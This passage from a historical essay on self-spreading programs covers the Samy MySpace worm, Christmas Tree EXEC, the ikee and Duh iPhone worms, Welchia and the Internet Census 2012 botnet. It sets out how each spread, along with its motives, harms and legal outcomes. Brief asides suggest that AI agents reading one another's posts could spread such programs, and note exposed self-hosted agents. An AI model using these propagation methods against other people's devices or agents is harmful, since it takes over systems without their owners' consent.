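Software suppliers and system administrators had neglected security. Berkeley had failed to act on the report from Santa Cruz. Users told GAO that several manufacturers still hadn't supplied fixes more than a month after the worm, and that many of the people who looked after research computers worked on them part-time and paid little attention to security. The Cornell commission found no agreed rules at the time for reporting Unix flaws, and said that Morris could hardly be blamed for keeping quiet about those he had found.

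Spafford replied that this was blaming the wrong people. Many sites had bought complete systems without the source code, the readable version of the programs that an expert would need to repair them. Others had no expert, or no money for new software. He wrote that holding them responsible was like blaming an arson victim because "she didn't build her house of fireproof metal". He also worried that excusing damage whenever an author claimed to have meant no harm would encourage more of it.

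The arson comparison suits a small laboratory that couldn't have fixed anything better than a manufacturer that could have fixed the flaws but didn't. But the manufacturers' customers lost the week's work, so they suffered for the manufacturers' neglect. The Cornell commission's reply covers both cases. It called the greater awareness of security an accidental by-product, and said that society does not condone burglary just because it "heightens concern about safety and security".

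It is hard to accept the defense that nothing milder would have worked, because Morris had already written about one weakness without attacking anybody, and a harmless demonstration of another took one evening. On Thursday, Bill Sommerfeld of MIT tested his theory about the second flaw by writing a small program that used it only to send back the word "Bozo!" A demonstration like that, shown to the right people at Berkeley before November 2, might have been ignored as the Santa Cruz report was, but it would have been worth trying before releasing a worm.

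The benefits also wore off quickly. In November and December 1988, intruders entered computers at several sites, including Lawrence Livermore and the Mitre Corporation, through a different Unix flaw. Berkeley had distributed a fix in October, but Livermore was waiting for another manufacturer's version, and Mitre had installed it on many of its machines but not on the one the intruders found. In 2003, Spafford wrote that programmers had produced hundreds more flaws of the same type as one the worm had used.

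## Christmas Tree EXEC, 1987, and the Samy worm, 2005

Christmas Tree EXEC, which a West German student released eleven months before the Morris worm, was a greeting card that people received from someone they knew, ran themselves and unknowingly passed on. It didn't need the software flaws and guessed passwords that the Morris worm mostly relied on. In 2005 Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old programmer in Los Angeles, released a worm on the social network MySpace that also spread through people's contacts and brought him about a million new "friends" in less than a day. Neither program destroyed files, and both authors said they had only their own friends in mind.

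### A greeting card that people ran themselves

Christmas Tree EXEC was a program for IBM mainframes, large computers that many people shared through terminals. Anyone who ran it saw a Christmas tree made of asterisks and best wishes for the next year. The program also read two files in the person's account that listed the people and computers they were regularly in touch with. It sent a copy of itself to everyone listed, then deleted itself. File names on these computers could have at most eight letters, so people often call the program CHRISTMA EXEC.

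The file arrived as readable text, so a cautious recipient could have read it before running it. Ducklin (2022), in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm*, suggests that people who couldn't program would normally have ignored a page of code, but the worm's author had included a message inviting them to run the file and enjoy themselves, and telling them that "browsing this file is no fun at all". *Viruses and Worms* (2003) calls the program an early example of social engineering, which means tricking or persuading people instead of attacking their computers.

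Christmas Tree EXEC was a worm in the broad sense that also covers ILOVEYOU. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003) call it a network worm in *Merry christma*.

The networks that carried Christmas Tree EXEC suited it well. Frantz (1999), in *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party*, quotes a message from December 21, 1987, in which Ross Patterson, a user of the American academic network BITNET, listed the reasons. Many machines ran the same IBM system, people could send each other unrequested files that the recipient could run immediately, and almost everyone kept an address book in the same standard place. Patterson thought the internet was safe from this particular program because it lacked these things. By the time Frantz quoted him, the Melissa email worm was spreading among office PCs that had equivalents of all three.

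A worm that uses an address book wastes far fewer tries than Code Red, which picked addresses at random. If each person who runs a greeting card has 50 correspondents, the average number of new runs from each one (R) is above 1 as long as more than 2% of recipients run it. If 4% run it, R is 2, and the network carries 25 files for every new person who runs the program, mostly to people who never open them. The real R would fall quickly, since colleagues appear in each other's address books and many copies go to people who already have one. As Ducklin notes, the traffic was the program's only damaging effect.

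### From Clausthal to IBM

Virus Bulletin (1990), a British trade journal, dates the first known infection to 1 p.m. GMT on December 9, 1987, at the university in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, where the program's author was a student. The program spread to the European Academic Research Network (EARN), which IBM had helped to pay for, then to BITNET, and then to VNET, IBM's private network.

Accounts disagree about when Christmas Tree EXEC reached IBM. Virus Bulletin gives December 15 for the first infection inside the company and says the network came to a standstill two days later. Kaspersky's *Year 1987* says the worm had flooded the network by December 13. Linda Nardin, an IBM spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, said the file spread through the company on December 11 and that staff stopped it the same day. Her date is probably the best, because she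 was speaking only weeks later for the company that ran the network.

It is also unclear how bad the day was. Time's account follows Steve White, an IBM researcher who later co-wrote *Merry christma* and the study of floppy-disk viruses. While White and his coworkers were looking at the drawing, the program was mailing itself to their correspondents. Someone broadcast a warning over the loudspeakers, but it came too late, and the mail system crashed. Nardin said only that the extra traffic had slowed the mail at major IBM sites across the United States, and called it "an inconvenience, really". As a spokeswoman, she had reason to play down the problem, so White's version is easier to believe. It is consistent with her statement that the damage was limited to the mail network.

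The student said he had wanted to send Christmas greetings to his friends within the university. This explains why the program drew a tree, but not why it sent itself to everyone in each recipient's address book, which would take it to people he had never met. He may have assumed that his friends mostly wrote to each other, so the copies would stay within the same small circle. That would be an easy mistake to make, and one friend with a correspondent at another university would be enough to spread the program beyond his own. But his explanation comes from him alone and at second hand, and there is little else to test it against.

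Little is on record about what happened to him afterwards. Virus Bulletin doesn't name him or mention any charge or punishment. Nardin would say only that IBM had traced the file to a source outside the company, in West Germany, that was allowed to send mail to IBM's staff.

### How IBM and the universities got rid of it

IBM's staff trapped the file as it passed through the network, told employees to delete any copies they received, and wrote a program that removed it from the system. Because IBM ran all of VNET, the same people could take these steps across the whole network.

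The academic networks had no equivalent. BITNET was a cooperative in which each university leased its own line to a neighbour and ran its own computers. Staff could delete copies from their own users' mail but not from another university's, and one missed copy could restart the spread whenever somebody ran it.

According to Cluley, in *A short history of Christmas malware*, the program resurfaced in 1990 and forced IBM to shut down a network of 350,000 terminals. It might have been an old copy, as Walker had feared with ANIMAL, or someone might have typed it in again. That spring, Virus Bulletin complained that a book on viruses had printed the complete program.

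### Kamkar's prank

Kamkar told his story on the podcast Darknet Diaries. He had joined MySpace because his friends were there, and he started by playing with his own profile. The site allowed twelve photos, so he found a way to post a thirteenth. It didn't offer "In a Hot Relationship" as a relationship status, so he found a way to add that too.

The second trick depended on a flaw called cross-site scripting. A website with this flaw lets a member put a small program on a page, and the browser of anyone who views the page runs it as if it were part of the site. Visitors to MySpace were usually logged in, so a program on Kamkar's profile could do almost anything on the site that the visitor could.

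An early version of Samy Kamkar's program made visitors to his profile add him as a friend and put the line "but most of all, Samy is my hero" at the bottom of their own profiles, but it didn't copy itself. Few people looked at his profile, and after a few nights the program had affected perhaps one person, he says in Techopedia's *Samy Kamkar*. He wanted it to go a little faster, so he made it also copy itself to each visitor's profile. He imagined he might have 50 or 100 new friends within a month.

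Kamkar has called the Samy worm "a prank gone terribly wrong", and its design supports that description. It stole nothing, and it put his name on every profile it reached, which a thief would be unlikely to do. But he told Darknet Diaries that he messaged a friend just before releasing it, and that the friend answered, "hey, don't do that." There isn't much reason to doubt this account, since it makes him look worse.

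He had also thought about how the worm would multiply. Writers Write's *Teen Hacks His Way to MySpace Popularity* quotes a page he put online at the time, where he reasons that if 5 people viewed his profile, he would gain 5 friends, and if 5 people viewed each of theirs, he would gain 25 more. After that, he wrote, the maths got difficult. In another interview that month, he said anyone could see the growth would be exponential, but that he "had no idea it would proliferate so quickly".

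His tone has changed. In 2005 he joked that when the count hit 200,000 he went out for a burrito, to enjoy whatever freedom he had left, and his website linked to Samy T-shirts for sale. In later interviews he says he was terrified and regretted it immediately. He may well have felt both ways, but the later version also suits someone who now works in computer security.

### One doubling an hour

Kamkar released the worm just after midnight on October 4, 2005. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005) gives his figures, which he got by watching the total on his own profile. He had 200 friend requests after eight hours, and more than 2,500 new friends and 6,400 further requests after 13 hours. The total was 200,000 a few hours later and reached a million less than 20 hours after the release. MySpace didn't answer Computerworld's questions. In the podcast, Kamkar remembers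 waking up to 10,000 new friends, but the figures he gave in October 2005 are probably more accurate.

Doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576, so a million in 20 hours is one doubling an hour on average. The stages in between fit this surprisingly well:

| Hours after release | Profiles reached | Average time per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 63 minutes |
| 13 | 8,900 | 55 minutes |
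| 20 | 1,000,000 | 62 minutes |

The worm was therefore doubling about as fast while Kamkar slept as it was that evening, when the numbers frightened him. By the time he had 200 new friends, it had already completed nearly 8 of its 20 doublings. About half of the million arrived in the final hour. If MySpace had closed the site five hours sooner, the total would have been around 31,000. At the same pace, the worm would have reached all 32 million MySpace members in another five hours, though growth would have slowed as uninfected profiles became scarce.

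To keep up that pace, each infected profile needed only about one new visitor an hour, and MySpace had 9.5 billion page views in September 2005, or roughly 3,700 a second. Kamkar told Darknet Diaries that by the end the worm was reaching 3,000 people a second, which can hardly be right, because most page views on the site would have had to infect someone new. *Cross-Site Scripting Worm Floods MySpace*, a post by DJ_Vegas on the technology site Slashdot, gives 1,000 users every few seconds. That is much more plausible, since doubling once an hour from a million means about 190 new profiles a second.

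Members could do very little about the worm. Some tried to delete Kamkar from their friends, but the site then returned them to their own profile, where the worm ran again and added him back. Almost nobody removed it early, so nothing brought R down.

Kamkar couldn't stop it either. He deleted the program from his own profile, which made no difference because thousands of other profiles already had it. He also wrote to MySpace anonymously, posing as a puzzled user, and explained in detail what the problem was and how to fix it. It isn't clear that anyone there read the message. Morris's friend had sent a similar warning in 1988, but it arrived too late to help.

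### Why MySpace could end it alone

That evening MySpace deleted Kamkar's profile and then took down the whole site. It was back a few hours later, without the worm.

Closing the site worked because every copy of the worm was on MySpace's own servers and could run only when somebody viewed a profile. The staff could then clean the profiles without new infections appearing. Kamkar hadn't built in a stop mechanism like the one at PARC, but MySpace could stop the worm without one, and without needing a million members to follow instructions.

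IBM had much the same power over VNET in 1987 and used it. The main difference between the two outbreaks is that Christmas Tree EXEC had also spread to machines at dozens of other institutions. Cleaning up VNET did not remove the copies at Clausthal or at the universities on BITNET, and the connections that had let the file into IBM were still there.

The shutdown took the site away from about 31 million people whose profiles were fine. Computerworld reported that the worm itself did little damage, so those few hours offline were probably the worst of the harm. Even a company that owns the servers may not be able to end an outbreak quickly, because it can delete every copy and still face new ones if the flaw stays open and people keep writing variants. When a similar worm struck Twitter some years later, the company at first counted only about 200 affected accounts, but InternetNews' *Twitter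 Still Under Siege by Worm* found it still fighting a fourth variant two days after the first.

### The plea and the sentence

Kamkar heard nothing for months and thought he had got away with it. About six months after the release, agents from the Secret Service's electronic crimes task force and the Los Angeles district attorney's office met him at his car with a search warrant. They took his computers, Xbox and iPod, and also searched his office. He says prosecutors at first wanted prison and a lifelong ban on using computers.

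Kamkar meant no harm, but he pleaded guilty in Los Angeles Superior Court to a felony under California's computer crime law. According to MySpace's summary of the terms, reprinted in TechSpot's *MySpace speaks about Samy Kamkar's sentencing*, he got three years of formal probation and 90 days of community service, had to pay restitution to MySpace, and could use a computer and the internet only for work. SC Media's *MySpace superworm creator sentenced to probation, community service* adds that the amount of restitution and the length of the internet restriction were not disclosed.

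Kamkar remembers the computer ban as stricter than that. In the podcast he says he couldn't touch a computer at all, and that the ban was for life on paper but the court lifted it after about two years because he had behaved well. Techopedia gives four years. MySpace's statement, issued the day after the plea, is probably the better guide to the terms, although MySpace was the victim and may have left things out. The community service is consistent, since the 720 hours Kamkar recalls spending picking up litter equal 90 eight-hour days.

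TechSpot thought Kamkar had got off lightly compared with other people convicted of computer crimes in those years. Kamkar has said he learned not to change things that belong to other people, whether a company's server or someone's profile.

### Borrowed trust

Both programs used permissions that people already had. An IBM employee could read their own address book and send files to the people in it, so a program that the employee ran could do the same. A MySpace member could add friends and edit their own profile, and so could a program running in that member's browser. To both systems, the programs' actions looked like ordinary activity by a legitimate user. Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security told Computerworld that firewalls and antivirus software did not stop attacks like Kamkar's, because the affected user was already behind the firewall.

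With each step, the greeting card also came from someone the recipient had more reason to trust, although nobody along the way knew any more about what it did. Many people at IBM might have deleted a strange program from a student in Clausthal, but they received it from a colleague. That colleague hadn't examined it and had probably run it because it came from another colleague. Something similar could happen among agents that read one another's posts while logged in to their operators' accounts.

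Trust played a smaller part on MySpace. People often chose which profiles to view based on friendship, but viewing an infected profile was enough to spread the worm, without their having to believe or agree to anything. Virus Bulletin's lesson from Christmas Tree EXEC was that users should be wary of running unfamiliar programs, however intriguing they seemed. That was good advice for someone who received the greeting card in 1987, but a MySpace member in 2005 could have followed it only by staying off other people's profiles.

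## The ikee iPhone worm, 2009

Ashley Towns, a 21-year-old programmer from Wollongong, Australia, released the ikee worm in early November 2009. It spread between iPhones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, and it changed their wallpaper to a photograph of Rick Astley, the 1980s pop singer whose "Never Gonna Give You Up" is the basis of a popular internet prank. Nobody could stop ikee the way MySpace could end the Samy worm, by closing its own site for a few hours. About two weeks after ikee's release, criminals released a very similar program that targeted customers of a Dutch bank.

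### How the owners had opened their phones

Apple let iPhones run only apps it had approved, but owners could "jailbreak" their phones with a free tool that removed the limits. *Implications of Social and Organizational Structure in Large-Scale Malware Pandemics* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2010) reports that some did so to get apps Apple had refused, and others to use a phone company it hadn't authorised. It puts the share of owners who jailbroke their phones at roughly 10%, though the survey it cites has 8.43% in its title. Intego's *iPhone worm creates botnet, copies personal data* (2009) gives 6–8%.

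Many jailbroken phones also ran SSH, a service that lets someone log in to a device from another computer. Some jailbreaking tools left it running, and other owners installed it later. Willis (2009) explains in *What lessons can be learned from the iPhone worms?* that every iPhone shipped with the same administrator password. This hardly mattered on an ordinary iPhone, because outsiders had no way to log in. Once SSH was running, though, anyone who could reach the phone over a network and knew the password could take control of it.

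Porras and colleagues call an infection "a self-inflicted wound", but they also point out that jailbreaking alone didn't let the worm in, since owners who had changed the password were safe. Towns said the instructions included this step in bold letters, and he had changed his own password at once. Almost nobody else seems to have done so. He wrote in a comment in the worm's code, which Cluley reprints in *First iPhone worm discovered*, that he scanned part of his phone company's network, found 27 devices running SSH and could log in to 26 of them.

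That is a small sample from one network, but 26 of the 27 people ignored the warning, so it wasn't working. iTnews' *'Silly' iPhone owners deserve what they get* blames the people who made jailbreaking so easy that owners did it without knowing what they were changing. These owners were hobbyists who had followed a guide to get an expert's access to their phones, and most didn't know what an expert would do next.

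Willis describes an argument over whether Apple, the makers of the jailbreaking tools or the owners should have dealt with the password. The tool makers probably had the easiest remedy. On Maemo, another mobile operating system, a user could install SSH with one click, and the installer then asked for a new password. A similar prompt on the iPhone would have taken each owner a few seconds and left ikee with very few targets. Some operators of self-hosted agents made a comparable mistake in 2026 by leaving their agents reachable without a password.

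### Boredom, a joke and a warning

Towns gave several reasons for the worm. In a comment in the code, he wrote that he was bored and couldn't believe owners hadn't read the instructions. He said in iTnews' *Jailbroken iPhones fall victim to Australian virus* that he wanted to have fun and that his "immature side" had taken over. Khaleej Times reported that he told the Australian broadcaster ABC the worm was poking fun and "hopefully waking people up a little". By December he was claiming purely altruistic motives, according to Martin's *Ikee author develops iPhone apps; Apple sees no need for security* (2009).

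The comments in the code are the best evidence, because he wrote them before anyone had accused him of anything. He did make the security point in them, but scornfully. In one, he wrote that people are stupid and that the worm is there to prove it, then added "who cares, its only your bank details at stake". He later said he had meant this sarcastically and regretted it.

The worm was a poor warning. Its wallpaper read "ikee is never going to give you up" and didn't mention passwords. A few days earlier, a Dutch teenager had broken into iPhones through the same weakness and demanded about €5 from each owner, but he at least told them that their phones were insecure. According to Cluley, the latest of four versions of ikee also tried to hide its presence, which would have made it harder for owners to notice that they had something to fix. Curiosity doesn't explain the release either, since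 Towns already knew from his scan how many people had kept the standard password. The release looks most like a joke, with a security lesson as a secondary purpose.

The joke did harm that Towns hadn't considered. The first version copied wallpaper from one phone to another, so some owners' private photographs, including one of a child, ended up on strangers' phones. Towns told iTnews that he "didn't quite think things over too much". The worm's constant search for new phones also used up data that owners had to pay for. One owner said he was $200 over his monthly limit, although he had no proof that ikee was responsible. Towns admitted he had never thought about the bills.

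### "No more than 10 or 15 people"

Towns wrote the worm through the night and tested it half asleep. He thought it would reach "no more than 10 or 15 people", he said in an interview quoted in Cult of Mac's *iPhone Worm Creator Says “Oops!”*. This is hard to reconcile with his own scan, which had found 26 open phones before he wrote the worm. He may have been too tired to think of the scan, or he may have later remembered expecting fewer infections than he really had.

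His own phone infected about 100 others, and each of those searched for more phones to infect. He told ABC he had "no idea" how far the worm had spread beyond the first hundred, whereas Kamkar could watch a total rising on his profile.

Some limits on the worm's spread were luck. Towns says in *No regrets from Aussie IPhone virus creator* (2009) that he also aimed it at two other phone companies, Telstra and Vodafone, but their firewalls blocked it. It could therefore spread only through Optus, his own phone company, and any Wi-Fi network that vulnerable phones shared. The Next Web's *iPhone Virus Creator “Never Expected It To Go This Far”* (2009) reports that he built in no end date, and expects that owners will have to fix the problem without help from Apple or Optus. Optus told Computerworld that it didn't support jailbroken phones, so each owner had to clean up separately. The worm switched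 SSH off on phones it infected but didn't change the password, so an owner who switched SSH back on could catch it again.

Porras and colleagues estimated that the worm had about 21,000 victims within about a week, without giving a source. That figure is almost certainly too high. In late November, Cluley's *Ikee worm author gets job at iPhone app firm* cited an estimate by the app developer mogeneration that Australia had between 17,000 and 25,000 jailbroken iPhones. The midpoint of that range is exactly 21,000, so someone may have mistaken the number of phones that might be at risk for the number infected. The worm couldn't have reached many of those phones, because they didn't run SSH or used a network that blocked it. iTnews first reported hundreds of infections, and later, in *The Crunch*, "hundreds, probably thousands". Nobody counted the infections, but somewhere between several hundred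 and a few thousand seems reasonable.

### The version that targeted a bank

The criminal worm is usually called Duh, after one of its files. According to Porras and colleagues, the Dutch internet provider XS4ALL noticed it on November 18. Intego dates its discovery to November 21, and F-Secure announced on November 22 that it had a sample. Porras and colleagues say in their conclusion that the worm was released on November 23, which can't be right if the other dates are.

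Duh got in through the same standard password, but it made each phone check a server in Lithuania for new instructions every five minutes. This made the infected phones a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that one person can control. Instructions from the server redirected anyone who tried to visit the website of the Dutch bank ING to a copy that collected login details. Intego reported that Duh also sent the owner's text messages to the server, but Porras and colleagues found that its author had disabled that function in the released version. Duh also changed the phone's password, which made it harder for owners to regain control.

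Duh infected only a few hundred phones, according to a BBC report cited in Elmer-DeWitt's *Jailbroken iPhones infected, again* (2009). ING put a warning on its website and briefed its call centre staff, and the worm's server went offline soon after the outbreak. Porras and colleagues presume that the criminals used any login details they obtained for fraud, but give no figure for losses. Duh was probably less widespread than ikee but much more dangerous to the people it reached.

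### Did ikee help the criminals?

The criminals probably copied some of Towns's code. Intego's *More information about the iBotnet worm that attacks iPhones* reports "striking similarities" between Duh and ikee and concludes that Duh used some of the ikee code that had appeared online. Porras and colleagues call the designs nearly identical. Their list of the networks that Duh searched is almost entirely European, but it includes Optus in Australia, an odd target for a worm aimed at a Dutch bank. Optus might be left over from Towns's program, though the criminals could also have read in the news that it had vulnerable phones.

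The code was easy to find, and Intego says that Towns had made it public himself. *Worm author tells media he initially infected 100 iPhones*, by Cluley, reports that Towns said on Twitter that people were asking him for the code, and that Sophos, the security company where Cluley worked, asked him not to share it further. On November 10, eight days before XS4ALL noticed Duh, Harley wrote in *ikee iPhone iWorm iYukkkkk* (2009) that the code was already circulating and predicted that serious criminals would find it easier to produce something similar.

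But Duh might well have appeared without ikee. A Dutch teenager used the same weakness on November 2, two days before Towns created his worm, so anyone following the news in the Netherlands could have known about it. The criminals also had to write the code that controlled the phones, and people who could do that could probably have written the code that spread the worm. Ikee did give them a working example of how to get from phone to phone. Willis also calls the Dutch attack a worm, but Porras and colleagues describe the teenager finding phones and loading the program onto them himself, with no copying from one victim to the next.

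Ikee may even have hindered Duh, because the phones it infected no longer had SSH running and Duh couldn't enter them unless their owners turned it back on. The publicity presumably also persuaded some people to change their passwords, but there is no count of how many.

A line-by-line comparison could settle whether code was copied, particularly if both programs contained the same mistakes. Programmers working separately may solve a problem in the same way, but they seldom make identical errors, and Cluley thought Towns's code had plenty. However, The Next Web mentions a debate over whether Towns had himself copied code that European hackers had put online. If he had, both worms might descend from an earlier program.

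It is much harder to find out what the criminals would have done without ikee. Drafts or messages showing that they had started before ikee's code appeared would suggest that it made little difference, and records of them searching for the code and releasing Duh soon afterwards would suggest that it mattered, but no such records are public. Based on the available evidence, ikee probably saved them some work and brought Duh forward, perhaps by days or weeks, but it didn't reveal the weakness to them. Towns would still bear some responsibility for that help. Cluley had warned on November 8 that someone could adapt the worm for a more sinister purpose, and Towns himself had told ABC that a person with worse intentions could have read the victims' messages and email.

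### A job and no prosecution

Sophos polled 721 people, and three quarters said Towns had done iPhone users a favour. One in ten called the release reckless, and 15% thought the police should investigate, according to ITPro's *Was the release of an iPhone worm justified?*. The poll is weak evidence of what the people whose phones he infected thought. Some of them thanked him and others were abusive, he says in Computerwoche's *First iPhone worm spreads Rick Astley wallpaper*. He also received death threats, and strangers posted his personal details online.

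Cluley told ITPro that the responsible thing would have been for Towns to show a journalist the problem on his own phone. That would have demonstrated the problem just as well, and Towns already had a striking number to give the journalist. It might have reached fewer owners than a worm that made news around the world. But the worm got most of that coverage because it was the first on the iPhone and used a silly picture of Rick Astley, and an owner could easily read about the picture and miss the advice about passwords.

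It isn't clear how sorry Towns was. In iTnews' *iPhone virus maker regrets 'stupidity'*, he calls the worm "a pretty stupid thing to do" and answers "God yes" when asked if he regrets its spread. In *No regrets from Aussie IPhone virus creator*, an interview dated November 12, he stands by his decision to release it. He may have regretted how far the worm spread but not the joke itself.

The Australian Federal Police told Computerworld that they knew about the case but wouldn't say whether they would act, and Optus was equally noncommittal. Towns admitted that he hadn't really considered the law, which he called "quite naive of me". In late November, Cluley noted that the police still hadn't acted, and Towns seems never to have been charged. Kamkar had received three years' probation for a very similar prank.

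Instead, Towns got a job at mogeneration, the company that had estimated the number of phones at risk. On November 26 the company said that it had hired him after an interview and its iPhone developer test, which he passed "with flying colours", according to The Next Web's *iPhone Worm Hacker Lands a Developer Job* (2009). Rik Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro called the hiring a publicity stunt in iTnews' *Ikee worm author gets developer job*, and Cluley objected that plenty of young programmers who wouldn't have done anything so stupid deserved the chance just as much. The news came too late to have encouraged whoever wrote Duh, but in April another software company had offered a job to Michael Mooney, who had admitted to several attacks on Twitter.

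## Worms released to repair machines or to count them, 2003 to 2015

Ikee switched off the service it had used to get in, which may have protected some phones from the criminal worm that followed. Other people have also released self-spreading programs without device owners' consent, apparently to protect the devices. In 2003, Welchia deleted another worm and installed a security update. Linux.Wifatch, active by November 2014, removed harmful software from home routers. Between those releases, an anonymous programmer surveyed the internet and gave the results away, using about 420,000 badly protected devices without their owners' consent.

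### Welchia, 2003

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread among Windows computers through a security flaw. Microsoft had already published a patch to fix the flaw, but many owners hadn't installed it. About a week later another worm, Welchia, also called Nachi, arrived through the same flaw. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, downloaded the patch from Microsoft, installed it and restarted the computer. It also searched for more computers to infect.

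eWeek's *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* mentions two earlier attempts from 2001. Code Blue was meant to protect web servers from Code Red, and Cheese was meant to repair Linux computers that another worm had infected. Both worms spread on the internet, unlike CRClean.

Welchia's repairs were incomplete. Symantec analysts Peter Ferrie, Frédéric Perriot and Péter Ször reported in Virus Bulletin that it tried to install the patch only on computers set up for US English or for China, Korea, Japan or Taiwan. A computer set up for German got the worm without the patch. Welchia could also enter through a second Microsoft flaw that the patch did not fix.

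Most of the damage came from traffic. Vincent Weafer of Symantec, quoted in CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, said that Welchia was swamping networks and making it harder for administrators to clean up after Blaster. Downloading the patch also added traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that a large company's network could go down if too many of its computers downloaded the patch at once.

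On August 19, Welchia disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, and passengers queued at Vancouver airport while staff checked them in by hand. In Kentucky, it slowed the state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps, child support and vehicle registration. An official there told CBS News the worm did nothing very harmful to a PC itself but could slow it so badly that it might as well be switched off.

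The US Navy's experience is an especially strong case against calling Welchia helpful, because the Navy's shore network had no Blaster outbreak to cure. Its antivirus software had recognised Blaster and kept it out. Staff were still testing Microsoft's patch, since earlier patches had caused problems, and were about to install it when Welchia got in. The worm infected thousands of computers and nearly halted web services for 50,000 users, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003).

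Accounts differ on how bad it was. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and called it the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. In Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), a spokesman for EDS, the contractor that ran the network, spoke only of "intermittent problems". EDS had an obvious reason to play the trouble down, since its contract was worth almost $9 billion. But both descriptions could be roughly right, because people could still use the programs on their own computers but struggled to reach anything else.

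In September the worm got into the State Department's unclassified network. Staff cut the connections between Washington and the embassies while they worked out what it had done, and consular officers couldn't run background checks on visa applicants. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that the shutdown lasted nine hours and that a spokesman saw no reason to think the worm had damaged the system. The staff's caution caused the outage, but they could hardly have assumed that the stranger who wrote the worm meant well.

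Welchia also reached cash machines at two financial institutions. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, calls this the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines. The infected machines began searching for other computers to infect, which set off the banks' alarms, and the banks' systems automatically cut the machines off. The manufacturer, Diebold, had failed to install a patch that had been available for over a month.

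### Welchia's end date and its author

Welchia's author gave it an end date. The UC Davis notice *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* repeated a report that the worm would delete itself on January 1, 2004. The end date seems to have worked. In *Nachi*, a message to other network operators, Lewinski (2004) wrote that the worm had accounted for about half of all incoming traffic flows on his network and had then more or less died. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of infected computers before the new year, and that the rest lost the worm when they restarted.

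That is one operator's guess, but if it is roughly right, the end date removed more copies than administrators had in four months. The end date didn't help Air Canada or the Navy, because the worst disruption came in the first few days. Welchia had no known stop message like the one at PARC, so its author probably couldn't have ended it sooner. A shorter life would have meant less traffic but also fewer repairs.

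Nobody is known to have claimed the worm, so the evidence about motive comes almost entirely from the code. The patch and the end date suggest someone who wanted to help. Welchia also stopped when it received the ordinary Windows request to end a program, so anyone who noticed it could easily shut it down. But it disguised itself as a standard part of Windows and carried a list of networks to attack, most of them belonging to Chinese organisations. The Symantec analysts thought that its author had probably searched those networks for vulnerable computers beforehand.

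Welchia's deletion of Blaster is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks. Bontchev describes a much older virus, Den_Zuko, that removed a rival called Brain and took its place. The Symantec analysts preferred to call Welchia a "jealous worm". An attempt at repair still seems the most likely explanation, since an author who only wanted to displace Blaster had little reason to install a patch that also blocked Welchia's main route of infection.

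A second version appeared in February 2004 and removed a different worm, Mydoom.A. According to Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004), this version arrived on February 12, the day Mydoom.A was due to stop spreading.

Investigators traced one variant of Blaster to Jeffrey Lee Parson of Hopkins, Minnesota. Nobody seems to have been charged over Welchia.

### The Internet Census of 2012

The census began around 2011, when someone jokingly suggested trying a well-known factory-set password on random internet addresses and a programmer tried it. *Internet Census 2012*, which the programmer later published anonymously, estimates from a sample of about 100,000 addresses that anyone could log in to at least 100,000 devices. Most were home routers and television set-top boxes. The programmer uses "we" throughout the paper but writes near the end that "we is me," meaning one person.

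Using many devices was attractive because it was fast. In a talk at a conference on internet addressing, Shukla (2013) calculated that one device checking one address a second would need about 117.5 years to cover every allocated address. With 420,000 devices, it would take under three hours.

Each device could check about 36,000 addresses an hour and would on average find one more open device among them, so the author expected the number of devices to double about once an hour. About 16.5 doublings would turn one device into 100,000. A first trial covered the internet in roughly one night, and the author stopped installing the program after about 30,000 devices. Unlike Morris and Towns, who had badly misjudged how their worms would spread, this author took a sample, did the arithmetic and ran a limited trial first.

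Copies of the finished program found new devices, but the author's own system installed it on them, so it wasn't quite a worm, and one person controlled where it spread. Rapid7's *Internet Census 2012 Thoughts* (2013) calls it one of the few botnets built with good intentions and precautions. It ran on about 420,000 devices, roughly a quarter of the unprotected ones the author found. The author could count about 1.2 million of these individually and thought there were more.

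The paper's "Be Nice" section sets out the author's limits. The program ran at the lowest priority, shut down if something went wrong and stopped by itself after a while. It changed no passwords, and a restart wiped it from the device. The author ignored the traffic passing through the devices and whatever was connected behind them. The open machines included industrial controls and door security systems, so the author also left out all the rarer types of device.

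Some of these limits protected owners less than they seem to. Restarting a device removed the program, but the author rechecked every address every 24 hours and reinstalled it on devices that had restarted. The author also left a text file on each device that explained the project and gave an email address, but meant it for security researchers, internet providers and the police. Few owners would have known how to find it.

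The author also relaxed the rules when something interesting came up. About 70% of the open devices couldn't run the program, because they were too small, didn't use the Linux operating system or accepted only a few commands. For a few days the author had larger devices log in to some of these and trace routes across the internet, because "it was a fun idea".

During the first tests, the author found that a malicious botnet called Aidra was taking over the same devices. After entering a device, the census program then began blocking the connection it had used, to keep Aidra out. This also locked out owners who used that connection, though restarting the device removed the block. The author judged that the block would do much less harm than Aidra would. That judgment is probably right, but the author had promised not to interfere with the devices and was now deciding who could log in to them.

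SecurityWeek quotes the author's claim that "No devices were harmed during this experiment". The average load was light. In about three months in mid-2012, the devices sent about 4 trillion probes to test what was running at each address, or a little over one per second per device. The author also kept changing the roughly 1,000 devices that collected results, so that none used too much of its owner's connection. But an owner whose router slowed down or crashed would probably have blamed the router, and nobody systematically asked the owners. Almost everything known about the project comes from the person who ran it.

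The main motive was fun. The author didn't want to spend a lifetime wondering what it would have been like to command hundreds of thousands of devices, and reports that it "is really as much fun as it sounds like". The author also expresses the hope that publication would draw attention to default passwords, and Morris's defenders had made a similar argument for his worm. As with Towns, the warning seems to have been a secondary purpose.

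The survey ended in December 2012. By the time the paper appeared in March 2013, most copies of the program had stopped themselves, according to the author. The author released all the data into the public domain but withheld the code that ran on the devices, because the risk of abuse was too high. Nobody seems to have identified or charged the author.

### Linux.Wifatch

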